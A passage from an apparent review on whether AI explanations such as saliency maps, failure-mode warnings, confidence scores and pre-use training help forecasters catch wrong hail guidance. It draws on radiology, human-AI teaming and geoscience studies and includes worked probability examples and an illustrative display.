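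When the advice was right, physicians with boxes diagnosed correctly 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those with typical examples. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians with boxes also decided faster and tended to agree with the advice after less consideration, whether it was right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues warn that this could increase overreliance. Physicians' ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so a questionnaire would not have detected the effect.

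The typical examples resemble the similar past cases in the later Korean system and, to some extent, the 2022 predictor panel. The result gives no reason to think that such comparisons protect people from wrong advice much better than marked areas do. But no group received advice without an explanation, so the study can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none. Each physician also saw only two wrong suggestions.

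The effect of the boxes depended on the reader's expertise and on the confidence the AI displayed. When the AI's advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes than with typical examples only if the AI's stated confidence was low, while other physicians did so only if it was high. If this pattern held in weather offices, a display that persuaded new forecasters might have little effect on experienced ones, and results from testing one group would not reliably predict results for the other.

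The order in which people see a system's mistakes also affects their trust in it. Mahsan Nourani and colleagues (2020) had people review an image classifier with explanations and showed its mistakes either at the beginning or at the end, keeping its overall accuracy the same. Novices tended to rely on the classifier too much because they lacked the knowledge to detect its errors. People who knew the subject trusted it less throughout if they saw mistakes early, but adjusted their trust as they went along if they first saw correct results. A forecaster whose first saliency map highlights radar interference may therefore dismiss a product that is usually good.

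Researchers can also evaluate an explanation by testing whether it helps people predict what the model will do next. Kayser and colleagues describe this as arguably the closest measure of full transparency, though they consider it hard to apply in radiology. Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) ran such a test with an ordinary image classifier, using saliency maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. The maps helped participants notice some of the features the classifier was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. Forecasters would need to make such predictions to anticipate failures, and knowing that a model is sensitive to strong echoes does not tell them what it will predict for an unfamiliar storm.

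Research since 2025 has also examined explanations written by language models. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer and colleagues, 2026) found that the format of these explanations affected radiologists' decisions. Step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnostic performance and helped radiologists rely on the advice more appropriately. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors are used to that format. The finding doesn't apply directly to heat maps, but it suggests that a familiar presentation is not necessarily safe.

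### From X-rays to weather fields

Like these readers, forecasters are trained to interpret images, often work under time pressure, and have other evidence to compare with the model's prediction. But an image checked for a missing component or a lung lesion already contains the answer, even if the lesion is hard to see. A radar image cannot show hail that has yet to fall, so a saliency map can at most highlight current conditions from which hail may develop.

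The biggest benefit of heat maps in the factory may have been showing workers where the model had detected a possible defect, which a score alone did not show. Forecasters usually have the equivalent information already, because the guidance displays predicted hazards on a map. A saliency map would have to improve on that display rather than on a score alone.

The location of a highlighted area is also harder to judge in weather forecasting. On a chest X-ray, colours outside the lungs are a fairly good sign that a pneumonia model has gone wrong, although this was not enough for Jabbour's clinicians to recognise the fault. Weather has no such boundary, because a good forecast for one town may depend on rain that is still far to the west. A bright patch far from the town could mark that approaching rain or reflect a meaningless correlation. The edge of the radar's coverage in the Korean example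 was ambiguous for the same reason.

An X-ray is a single image, whereas weather models often take in many fields at once. A global model that used six variables at 13 heights and two times would have 156 input fields, and a full explanation of a single output would need a map for each. Developers can add the maps together, but this may hide important influences. If moist air near the ground raises the predicted chance of a storm by 20 percentage points and a warm layer above the same place lowers it by 20, the sum is zero and the place looks unimportant. Adding the sizes of the two effects without their signs would make the place bright on the map, but the forecaster couldn't tell that they opposed each other.

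A lesion is either present or absent, so researchers can count how often radiologists overrule a wrong prediction. They could do the same for yes-or-no weather warnings, but not for a single probability forecast.

Forecasters have the advantage of learning the outcome soon, so they could study heat maps from past failures. This would help only if the maps differed between good and bad forecasts, which depends partly on whether the colours reflect the model's computation.

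The factory result is most likely to apply to forecasting when errors are visible in the inputs. If a prediction of heavy rain depends on bright-band echoes from melting snow, a forecaster can check the temperature profile and see that the radar is probably exaggerating the rain. Like the factory worker, the forecaster has a particular place to inspect and something to compare it with.

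## Computational tests of whether a saliency map can expose a wrong forecast

A saliency map can help a forecaster catch wrong guidance only if it tends to look different when the guidance is wrong. Suppose the guidance is right 80% of the time, and the map looks physically plausible in 90% of cases when the guidance is right and 80% when it is wrong. Out of 1,000 forecasts, 880 would have plausible maps, and the guidance would be right in 720 of those and wrong in 160. A plausible map therefore raises the probability that the guidance is right from 80% to only 82% (720/880).

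This is an application of Bayes' rule, which is easiest to read in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{plausible})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{plausible})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{plausible}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{plausible}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction measures how informative a plausible map is. Here it is 0.9/0.8, so the odds rise from 4:1 to only 4.5:1. If the map looked plausible in 30% of wrong cases, the fraction would be 3 and the odds would rise to 12:1. The table keeps the other numbers the same and shows how much the odds depend on how often wrong guidance comes with a plausible map.

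| Wrong guidance with a plausible map | Chance guidance is right after a plausible map | Chance guidance is right after an implausible map |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 82% | 67% |
| 30% | 92% | 36% |

In the middle row, the guidance is probably right even when the map looks implausible. A forecaster with no other evidence should accept the guidance whether or not the map looks plausible, so the map can't improve a yes-or-no decision. In the last row, a forecaster who rejects guidance with an implausible map is right 86% of the time instead of 80%.

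As guidance becomes more accurate, it is harder to justify rejecting a forecast because of its saliency map. If 10% of right forecasts have implausible maps and the guidance is right 80% of the time, rejecting forecasts with implausible maps removes more wrong forecasts than right ones only when more than 40% of wrong forecasts have such maps. If the guidance is right 90% of the time, that threshold rises to 90%. Above about 91% accuracy, rejection would remove more right forecasts than wrong ones even if every wrong forecast had an implausible map. An implausible map could still prompt a forecaster to take a second look or lower a probability a little.

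AI guidance tends to be right less often when the forecaster disagrees with it, so a saliency map could change more decisions in those cases. But forecasters also judge the map's plausibility less reliably then, because they rely on the same understanding of the atmosphere that led them to disagree.

### Faithful, plausible and right

Using a saliency map to catch errors involves three claims: that the map reflects what the model computed, that it fits the forecaster's understanding of the atmosphere, and that the forecast is right. These invented hail forecasts show that each claim can be true when the other two are false.

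| Situation | Map faithful? | Map plausible? | Forecast right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model predicts hail because of radar interference, the map marks the interference, and no hail falls | Yes | No | No |
| The model makes the same mistake, but the display draws a smooth patch over the storm's core without consulting the model | No | Yes | No |
| The model correctly predicts hail from the storm's core, but the map is random speckle from a badly run explanation method | No | No | Yes |

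The map exposes the error only in the first case. In the second it hides the error, and in the third it could lead the forecaster to reject a good forecast.

A map can also be faithful and plausible while the forecast is wrong, because many errors don't change which inputs were influential. A model that receives only radar data has no humidity data, so its map can't show that dry air is about to make the storm dissipate. A small error in the measured starting conditions may grow into a large forecast error without making the map look odd.

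### Whether the map depends on the model

A faithful map should change when the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods for this by replacing a model's learned weights with random numbers and comparing the new map with the original. A method that only traced the edges of rain echoes would fail this test because it would give the same map for the trained and random models, even though a forecaster might find that map plausible.

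*GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that computes attribution maps for AI weather models and lets an analyst step through them by variable, height and forecast time. The team tested four attribution methods on three forecasts from Aurora, Microsoft's global AI weather model, randomizing all of the model's weights five times per forecast. The maps from integrated gradients and from two methods that blur parts of the input went almost blank in all 15 runs. Plain-gradient maps did so in 10 runs and kept only a negligible trace in the other five.

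The maps therefore depend on what Aurora learned. But the test was probably easy to pass, because the randomized model hardly responded to its inputs and all four methods measure such responses. Koprolin and colleagues treat it as a necessary check that doesn't establish scientific validity. A map can also pass without helping anyone spot a shortcut in the model that they didn't already suspect. For example, if a model relied on the overall brightness of images from one badly calibrated radar, a faithful map might colour the whole image faintly and give the forecaster no particular area to question.

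Another of their checks showed that a map can be mostly noise. RISE, one of the blurring methods, masks random parts of the input and records how the forecast changes. Two independent runs on the same forecast produced maps with an average correlation of 0.06 when each run used 32 masks, and 0.68 when each used 1,024. A developer who used few masks to save time could give two forecasters very different maps of the same forecast.

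Developers' display choices also affect how plausible a map looks. Aurora takes in the state of the atmosphere at two successive times, but GeoXplain shows attributions only for the later one, partly because it represents the current weather and partly because the maps were easier to interpret this way in preliminary tests. This makes sense in a tool for exploration, but choosing displays for readability may also make maps of wrong forecasts look plausible more often.

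Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *Finding the right XAI method*, scored explanation methods on randomization and four other properties.

| Property | What a good score means |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Small changes to the input barely change the map |
| Faithfulness | Altering inputs that the map marks as important changes the prediction more than altering others |
| Randomization | Randomizing the model changes the map |
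| Complexity | The map concentrates on a few inputs |
| Localization | The map concentrates where researchers expect the relevant signal |

Bommer and colleagues used two neural networks to estimate which decade annual temperature maps from climate simulations came from. They used a random map as the baseline for every score. Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, and gradients multiplied by the input did well on robustness, faithfulness and complexity, but worse on randomization. Plain gradients and three variants that average over added noise were about as robust and did better on randomization, but worse on faithfulness and complexity. Some results also changed with the type of network, so they recommend testing methods on the specific task.

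Faithfulness probably matters most for catching errors, since an unfaithful map can't reveal what the model relied on. But none of the five scores compares the maps of right and wrong predictions, so a method could do well on all of them and still produce the same kind of map for both.

Some of these properties also suit weather poorly. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* includes the objection that near a threshold, a small change in the atmosphere can have a large effect, so a faithful map should change a lot too. A robust map, which changes little, could then mislead forecasters on the days when they most need help. Faithfulness tests that add random noise have another problem, which Essafouri, Seznec and colleagues encountered in *A Framework for Explainable AI in Weather Forecasting*. The noise can turn a balanced atmosphere into a physically impossible state, for instance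 one that violates conservation of mass, and the model's response to such a state may reveal little about how it handles real weather.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by inventing a problem for which they know the correct attributions. Mamalakis and colleagues published a benchmark of this kind for the geosciences in 2022. It computes each output by applying a separate function to each input and adding the results, so each result is that input's exact contribution. Researchers can train a network on this data and compare the network's saliency maps with the known contributions.

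The benchmark showed that contribution and sensitivity are different quantities. In the earlier example, wind shear had the largest plain gradient but received only half the attribution from integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. A gradient map measures sensitivity, so it need not match the known contributions.

A map may differ from the known contributions because the network learned a different formula that fits the data about as well, rather than because the explanation method failed. Bommer and colleagues make a similar objection to treating such benchmarks as the truth about a model. In real weather fields, many inputs also rise and fall together, such as humidity at neighbouring heights, so a method may divide the credit among them so that each looks unimportant.

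*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes a 2026 test on a system whose variables interact, as they do in the atmosphere. Edward Lorenz's 1963 equations, a classic example of chaos, describe how three quantities change over time:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=10(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(28-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z$$

The true sensitivities follow from these equations. For example, raising *x* by a tiny amount changes the growth rate of *z* by *y* times that amount. The researchers followed such changes forward in time to calculate, without a neural network, how much each forecast quantity should depend on each starting value. They then built corresponding references for attribution methods such as integrated gradients.

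The network predicted the system a short time ahead with a typical error of less than 1%. The sizes of its attributions generally agreed well with the reference for the same family of methods, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 except for one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. Their correlation with the reference for the other family was only 0.19 to 0.33. Much of the disagreement between methods therefore arose because they measure different things.

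The system circles in one of two stable loops and occasionally crosses to the other through an unstable corridor, where small errors grow quickly. Surprisingly, the network's sensitivities and attributions matched the physics best in the corridor, where its forecasts were worst. The researchers suggest that a network can have the wrong sensitivities in the stable loops and still forecast well, because errors grow slowly there.

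An explanation that departed from the physics was therefore, if anything, a sign of a good forecast, which is the opposite of what a forecaster would need to detect errors. The pattern for forecast error was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.23 between the error and a measure of how unevenly small disturbances grow. The test also used a system of three equations, which is far simpler than the atmosphere. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that odd maps come with bad forecasts.

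### Accurate models with the wrong sensitivities

A similar mismatch appears when researchers compare models. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained four neural networks on simulations of a fluid heated from below, in which warm plumes rise and cool fluid sinks. All four forecast temperature and flow well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps.

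The researchers then chose one output, the average temperature in a small region 20 steps ahead, and computed its gradient with respect to the earlier state of the fluid. They compared this gradient with the simulation's exact sensitivities, averaging over 20 test runs.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Similarity to the true sensitivities | Relative error of the sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
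| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | about 2 |

A similarity of 1 means that two maps have the same pattern, and 0 means that their patterns are unrelated. A blank map would have a relative error of 1, so by this measure three of the four networks did worse on average than a blank map. The Swin Transformer made the second-best forecasts, but its sensitivities were no closer to the truth than those of the network with the worst forecasts. The true map had a continuous band extending upstream, whereas the Swin Transformer's map had scattered patches of opposite sign.

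Chen and colleagues call agreement with the physics "sensitivity fidelity". They tested fidelity to the model separately, by changing the starting state and running each network again. The forecasts changed much as the gradients had predicted, so the maps were faithful to the networks, but the networks had learned physically wrong dependencies.

Someone who judged the Swin Transformer's forecasts by its maps would often reject accurate ones, for good physical reasons. The odd maps were still useful, because networks with poorer sensitivities were also worse at predicting how uncertainty in the starting conditions would affect the outcome. This should concern developers who want to build an ensemble by running a model from slightly different starting states, even if its single forecasts are accurate.

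Global weather models can have the same problem. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast's sensitivities with those of a conventional physics-based model. GraphCast's lacked the expected upstream structure and were about ten times too strong for moisture. The gradients were numerically exact, so the discrepancy came from what the model had learned.

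### Maps from real weather

Other results are more encouraging. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) studied cyclone Xynthia, which killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. They computed how wind strength over the Bay of Biscay in a 36-hour AI forecast depended on the starting conditions, and compared the results with adjoint sensitivities from an earlier study that used a physics-based model.

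The two sets of maps were very similar. Both showed that a filament of moisture about 40 km wide was particularly important to the storm's growth. The AI model also reproduced an S-shaped pattern in the sensitivity to north-south wind west of Portugal, though its maps were coarser and their peaks generally weaker. Changing the starting conditions in the direction the gradients indicated strengthened the forecast storm, and the opposite change weakened it. Similar changes in areas of low sensitivity had little effect. These results are good evidence that the maps were faithful to the model.

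But parts of the maps looked wrong. The AI model was sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, and Baño-Medina and colleagues knew of no physical reason for this. It also depended so heavily on geopotential, which describes the height of pressure surfaces, that this partly masked the influence of other variables. Surface pressure responded less to the altered starting conditions than in the physics-based model, so they suspect that the AI model didn't link its variables consistently.

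A forecaster could have judged the explanation plausible from the moisture map or implausible from the upper levels. The forecast was good either way, with a smaller wind-energy error over the Bay of Biscay than ECMWF's physics-based model, although differences in starting data may explain part of that advantage. The study compared the two models' sensitivities only qualitatively because they used different starting data, variables and resolutions. It covers one successful forecast in detail, so it can't show how the maps would have looked if the forecast had failed.

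Saliency maps for rainfall forecasts can be much harder to read. At the European Geosciences Union's 2026 assembly, Essafouri and colleagues presented a study of a regional model trained on high-resolution French weather data. They computed how the forecast rain depended on the east-west wind at several heights. For a forecast one step ahead over Paris, the area where the wind influenced the forecast was almost four times as large high in the atmosphere as near the ground. They consider this realistic because upper-level weather patterns are broader.

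The individual maps, however, varied sharply from pixel to pixel, and the influence scattered over a wider area as the model forecast further ahead. Averaging the gradients over 50 slightly altered copies of the input blurred the noise without recovering a physical pattern. The team therefore summarized each map with an ellipse showing the centre and spread of the influence. These ellipses help developers compare variables, but an ellipse can also fit pure noise, and a forecaster couldn't tell from one whether the model had used a real front or a bad reading.

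Koprolin and colleagues examined an Aurora forecast of humidity about 1,500 metres above sea level over Zurich in July 2024. Integrated gradients highlighted temperatures southeast of the city and near Lyon, and RISE marked similar areas. At longer lead times, the highlighted areas shifted towards western France and northern Spain, where the wind blowing towards Zurich was coming from. The pattern is physically plausible, but the team warn that agreement with the weather map doesn't prove that the model used this mechanism. They don't report whether the humidity forecast was right, and they haven't yet tested their toolkit with weather or climate scientists.

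### The missing comparison

None of these weather studies measured how often maps looked plausible for right forecasts and for wrong ones. The Xynthia and Zurich examples each concern a particular forecast, and Chen and colleagues compared the average performance of different networks. The Lorenz experiment came closest, because it examined explanations and forecast errors throughout the same system. But it compared the explanations with exact equations, which a forecaster doesn't have, and didn't test whether a person would find the explanations plausible.

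Gradients can help trace an error after the event. In 2026, Vonich and Hakim used them to find corrections to GraphCast's starting conditions that reduced its ten-day forecast errors by 86%, according to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. But like the LIME analysis of the failed 2016 rainfall forecast, this works only once the outcome is known.

Researchers could make the missing comparison with archived forecasts instead of a live trial. They would generate maps with one fixed method and ask forecasters who didn't know the outcomes whether each map looked plausible. If the cases were independent, about 200 right and 200 wrong forecasts would be enough to detect a difference between 90% of maps judged plausible in one group and 80% in the other. Detecting a difference between 90% and 30% would take about a dozen of each. If forecasters found the maps equally plausible in both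 groups, judging plausibility could not help them decide when to reject the guidance.

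## Experiments on telling people where a model fails and how sure it is

Developers can tell forecasters directly where a model tends to fail and how sure it is, rather than showing them what drove a prediction and leaving them to judge whether it is wrong. US forecasters called information on failure modes and verification essential when they rated different kinds of information about guidance. Researchers have tested whether such information improves decisions, but mostly with members of the public doing tasks unrelated to weather.

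### Failure modes that people can learn

People can learn a model's weaknesses from experience only if its errors follow a pattern they can notice. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. A parsimonious boundary takes few conditions to describe, such as "the model fails on shallow storms". A stochastic boundary is only partly predictable, for example if the model fails on most shallow storms but not all of them. They found that parsimony, stochasticity and the task's dimensionality (the number of features that describe each case) all affected how well people understood the AI and performed with it. Simple, predictable boundaries were the easiest to work with.

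Learning where a model fails is hard because there are many possible failure rules. If five yes-or-no features describe each storm, there are 10 possible rules with one condition and 40 with two. With 20 features, there are 40 and 760. If the model always fails on a certain type of storm, a forecaster can rule out a wrong guess about the type after seeing the model succeed on one storm that fits the guess, but if it fails on only 60% of them, one success rules out nothing. A weather service might therefore do better with a slightly less accurate model whose errors are easy to describe, which is consistent with one US forecaster's preference for a model with consistent errors.

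Developers can tell people where a model tends to fail, so that they don't have to work it out themselves. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 online workers on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. On each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw a simulated AI's answers, and 25 saw those answers with warnings. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only three of ten from two weak groups, such as reviews with more than three exclamation marks. For items in these groups, the warning gave the AI's accuracy on that group, 40% for one and 20% for the other.

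The warnings clearly helped in one weak group, two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on these birds than people working alone, and the warning removed the harm. In the other five weak groups, the warnings made no significant difference.

This is surprising for the reviews, because there were only two possible answers. If an AI is right about only 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, anyone who always chooses the opposite answer will be right about 80% of them. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI even when it was probably wrong. A warning that hail guidance is unreliable in humid air could leave forecasters similarly unsure how to respond unless it also specifies whether the probability is usually too high or too low.

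Overall accuracy on the reviews and birds was significantly higher with the AI and warnings than with no AI, but it wasn't significantly higher on any task than with the AI alone. On the satellite images, people were already right about 90% of the time without help, so they had little to gain. The warnings didn't significantly change how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it, even on the bird task.

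Cabrera and colleagues also conclude that people relied more on the AI for items without a warning. The evidence for this is weaker, since they report no significant difference on those items between people who saw warnings and people who saw only the AI's answers. Greater reliance would be sensible if the list of failures were complete, but with an incomplete list, the absence of a warning could give forecasters false confidence where the AI has failures nobody has discovered.

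These experiments date from before 2025, and newer work has not settled which kinds of failure people can learn to handle. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper from July 2026, notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

### Training before people use the model

Reading a warning beside each case takes time, so another option is to teach people beforehand where the model fails. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated this in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. They recorded how people performed a task with and without an AI. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar cases in which people had relied on the AI when they shouldn't have, or ignored it when they should have used it. A language model described each group, for example as uncongested highways at night.

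Each group had its own short lesson. Participants judged an example with the AI's help and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then saw the description of the group, advice on whether to use the AI for it, the accuracy of people and the AI, and more examples. Participants later repeated the lessons in which they had judged wrongly.

The main task was to decide whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. About 50 people took part in each condition, and each person judged 20 images. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer, its confidence and a box around any traffic light it had detected. The AI alone was right 79.0% of the time.

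| Condition | Accuracy | Chose the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 78.5% | – |
| AI, no training | 77.2% | 16.5% |
| AI after practice with feedback but no rules | 80.4% | 24.4% |
| AI after training with rules | 82.6% | 25.5% |
| AI with the rules' advice on screen, no training | 81.4% | 21.4% |
| AI after training, with advice on screen | 79.9% | 66.5% |

Only the people who trained with rules and then worked without on-screen advice did significantly better than those who used the AI untrained. Mozannar and colleagues do not report separately how often people followed right and wrong answers, but the 5.4-point gain must have come from participants getting better at choosing when to follow the AI or at spotting traffic lights themselves. People and the AI were about equally accurate, so following it more often without discernment would have left accuracy almost unchanged.

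Practice may explain part of the gain, since people who practised without rules reached 80.4%. Those people also practised on examples chosen by a different algorithm, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the written rules. An earlier study by the same researchers suggests that the wording matters. Participants had to write their own descriptions of the groups. Only half wrote accurate ones, and they performed significantly better.

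Everyone in the traffic-light experiment, trained or not, first read a card listing the AI's accuracy on different kinds of image. Untrained participants were still no more accurate with the AI than without it, so reading such a list once may do little. Some categories were also hard to use. The AI was right on 90% of images with more than five traffic lights and 62% of those with one to four, but someone who can't tell whether a blurred image contains any traffic lights can't know which figure applies. For hail guidance, a failure mode would be useful only if forecasters could recognize it before any hail fell.

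Training did not help on a second task, in which people answered multiple-choice questions with advice from GPT-3.5, an early version of the model behind ChatGPT. They were right 52.8% of the time alone, 75.0% with the AI and 74.4% with the AI after training. The AI alone was right 72.9% of the time. The researchers suggest that the large gap in accuracy between people and the AI left little room for improvement, and that the AI's one-sentence explanations often indicated uncertainty anyway.

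Weather offices are more like the traffic-light task if their forecasters are about as accurate as the guidance. They also have archived storms to train on. Developers would need records of what forecasters predicted with and without the guidance to find the cases in which forecasters misjudge it. The outlooks from the 2022 trial partly provide these records.

### Confidence scores and explanations of uncertainty

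A model can also show how sure it is of each prediction. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, compared this with feature attribution. Participants saw eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered first, then chose between their own answer and the AI's. To convey confidence, the researchers told participants how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people, and they checked that these figures were accurate.

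In the first experiment, with 72 participants, people who did not see confidence scores switched to the AI at about the same rate regardless of its confidence. Those who saw the scores switched more often when its confidence was above 80%. They therefore relied on it more when it was more likely to be right, but their final answers were no more accurate.

In the second experiment, nine people saw a bar chart of each fact's Shapley value instead of a confidence score. The chart did not make them more likely to switch when the AI was surer, and they switched significantly less often than people who saw confidence scores. Accuracy again did not differ significantly. The result suggests that confidence scores are better for helping people decide when to rely on the AI, but Zhang and colleagues compared only nine people per group, and a chart of eight facts is much simpler than a saliency map.

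The confidence scores probably failed to improve accuracy because people and the AI found the same cases difficult. When the AI was unsure, participants were even less accurate than it was, so going back to their own answer didn't help. When it was very sure, they seldom disagreed with it. A low score is useful only to someone who has information the model lacks. Zhang and colleagues tried to give participants such an advantage by withholding marital status from one version of the model, but this lowered the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point. A forecaster who has just received a report of large hail may have a much bigger advantage over the guidance.

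If a certainty score helps, explaining why the model is uncertain might help more. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence*, and the experiment is also a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. They had 208 people check eight factual claims using a language model's verdict, a certainty score and two documents they could open. One group read why the model was more or less certain, such as a conflict between the documents. Another read why it reached its verdict, and a control group saw only the verdict and score in words. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research.

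| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between the groups were not significant. Participants who saw the verdict explanation used both right and wrong verdicts slightly more, and those who saw the uncertainty explanation used both slightly less, as one would expect if the explanations mainly changed how cautious people were. But Warren and colleagues designed the study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed smaller ones. Some participants also found the uncertainty explanations contradictory and confusing.

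Access to the documents may have mattered more than the explanations. People in all three groups used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, and they cited the documents more often than any other source for their decisions. But 83% of the control group opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that read explanations. Explanations similarly drew planners' attention away from the schedule in the nurse-scheduling study.

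The certainty scores themselves affected decisions. Participants used 62.6% of verdicts with scores above 50% and 46.5% of those with lower scores, although the experiment was designed so that high-scoring verdicts were no more likely to be right. People apparently follow a confidence score even when it is uninformative, so developers need to check its accuracy before showing it. The Korean team, for example, had to correct severe overconfidence before displaying percentages to forecasters.

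Weather research offers better evidence that telling people how uncertain a forecast is improves their decisions. In three experiments published in 2012, Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to act as the manager of a road maintenance company and decide whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a penalty if they froze. Everyone saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature, and some also saw its uncertainty or advice on what to do. People who saw the uncertainty made better decisions overall, taking precautions more often when they were needed and less often when they were not. They also trusted the forecasts more and were less discouraged from acting by larger forecast errors.

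The probability helps because the manager can weigh it against the costs. If salting costs $1,000 and the penalty is $6,000, it pays to salt whenever the chance of ice is above one in six. A manager who sees only a forecast low just above freezing can't tell whether the chance is 10% or 40%. But Joslyn and LeClerc's participants were forecast users, not forecasters, and they weren't combining the forecast with radar or other guidance.

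Hail guidance already comes as a probability, but a forecaster still needs to know whether that probability is reliable for the current type of storm. Suppose hail follows 70% of the model's 70% forecasts, so these forecasts are reliable on average. If a tenth of them involve an unusual type of storm that produces hail only 40% of the time, the other storms produce it about 73% of the time. The average then hides a 30-point error for the unusual storms, which are the cases where the forecaster needs a warning.

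### Deciding first and seeing evidence for every option

Changing the order in which people see information can also reduce overreliance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested several "cognitive forcing" measures, which make people think before they can accept advice. Some participants had to wait for the advice, some had to ask for it, and others had to make their own decision first. The measures were unpopular but reduced overreliance more than adding explanations alone did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

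Forecasters could decide first without a forced delay by noting a rough probability before opening the guidance. But experts may then stick to their own view. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists used AI advice less after deciding first, even though the AI was more accurate.

Le and colleagues tested a different approach, in which the AI recommends nothing and shows the evidence for and against every option. They measured evidence with a standard formula:

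$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log\frac{P(\text{feature}\mid\text{option true})}{P(\text{feature}\mid\text{option false})}$$

A positive weight supports the option and a negative one counts against it. In the earlier predictor panel example, half of hailstorms had a strong updraft. If 40% of harmless storms also have one, the updraft's weight in favour of hail is 0.22 (using natural logarithms). If only 5% do, the weight is 2.30.

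In the experiment, 302 people judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong for half of the houses. The first group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for and against that price. The second saw only that evidence, and the third saw the evidence for all three prices, also without a recommendation. The table shows how often each group chose the same price as the model.

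| What people saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% |
| Evidence for the hidden recommendation | 58.8% | 54.2% |
| Evidence for all three prices | 75.6% | 53.3% |

People who saw the evidence for every price agreed with right predictions 22 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, compared with about 8 points for people given a recommendation. They also had a better average Brier score, 0.27 instead of 0.29, and took no longer. Hiding the recommendation without showing the alternatives mostly made people agree with the model less often. The people given a recommendation already saw how each feature had influenced it, so the result suggests that a feature attribution for one answer is less useful than a comparison between answers.

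Showing all the evidence is less useful when the model is usually right. The third group agreed with right predictions 6.6 points less often than the first group and with wrong predictions 20.6 points less often. If those differences stayed the same, showing all the evidence would reduce accuracy if the model was right more than about 76% of the time, even if people who rejected a wrong prediction always found the correct price. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the extra rejections of right predictions would lower overall accuracy by about 5.9 points, while the extra rejections of wrong ones would raise it by at most 2.1.

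The evidence can also mislead people, because it comes from the same model. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, but the correct answer was high. Le and colleagues asked a second set of participants to explain their choices, and everyone who saw this evidence chose medium. A forecaster would have the same problem if a misleading radar image made every piece of evidence favour hail.

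### What a display for hail could look like

Parts of such a display already exist. The Korean systems show similar past cases and performance by type of rain. ProbSevere's guide describes a failure mode, but forecasters have to remember it when they read the probabilities on screen.

The following illustrative display combines these ideas for a single storm. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has tested whether it would improve forecasts.

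| Part of the display | Contents |
|---|---|
| Score | 40% chance of hail at least an inch across in the next hour |
| Reliability in similar past cases | Hail fell in 390 of 1,000 storms with scores near 40%, but in only 30 of the 120 that had a deep layer of warm air near the ground |
| Known failure mode that applies | Probability usually too high when a deep warm layer melts hailstones on their way down |
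| Observations to check | Height of the melting level in the latest balloon measurement; hail reports from this storm; the storm's core on a second radar |

The forecaster would first check the melting level. If the warm layer is as deep as the display assumes, 25% is a better starting point than 40%. If hail falls in a quarter of such storms, forecasting 25% instead of 40% improves the average Brier score from 0.210 to 0.1875.

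The remaining observations could move the forecast in either direction. Suppose someone has just reported inch-wide hail from this storm, and that such reports come from 40% of storms that go on to produce more large hail and 8% of those that don't. The report multiplies the odds of more large hail by five, from 1:3 to 5:3, which is a probability of about 63%. The forecaster's estimate would then be well above the model's original 40%, despite a warning that the model's probability was too high.

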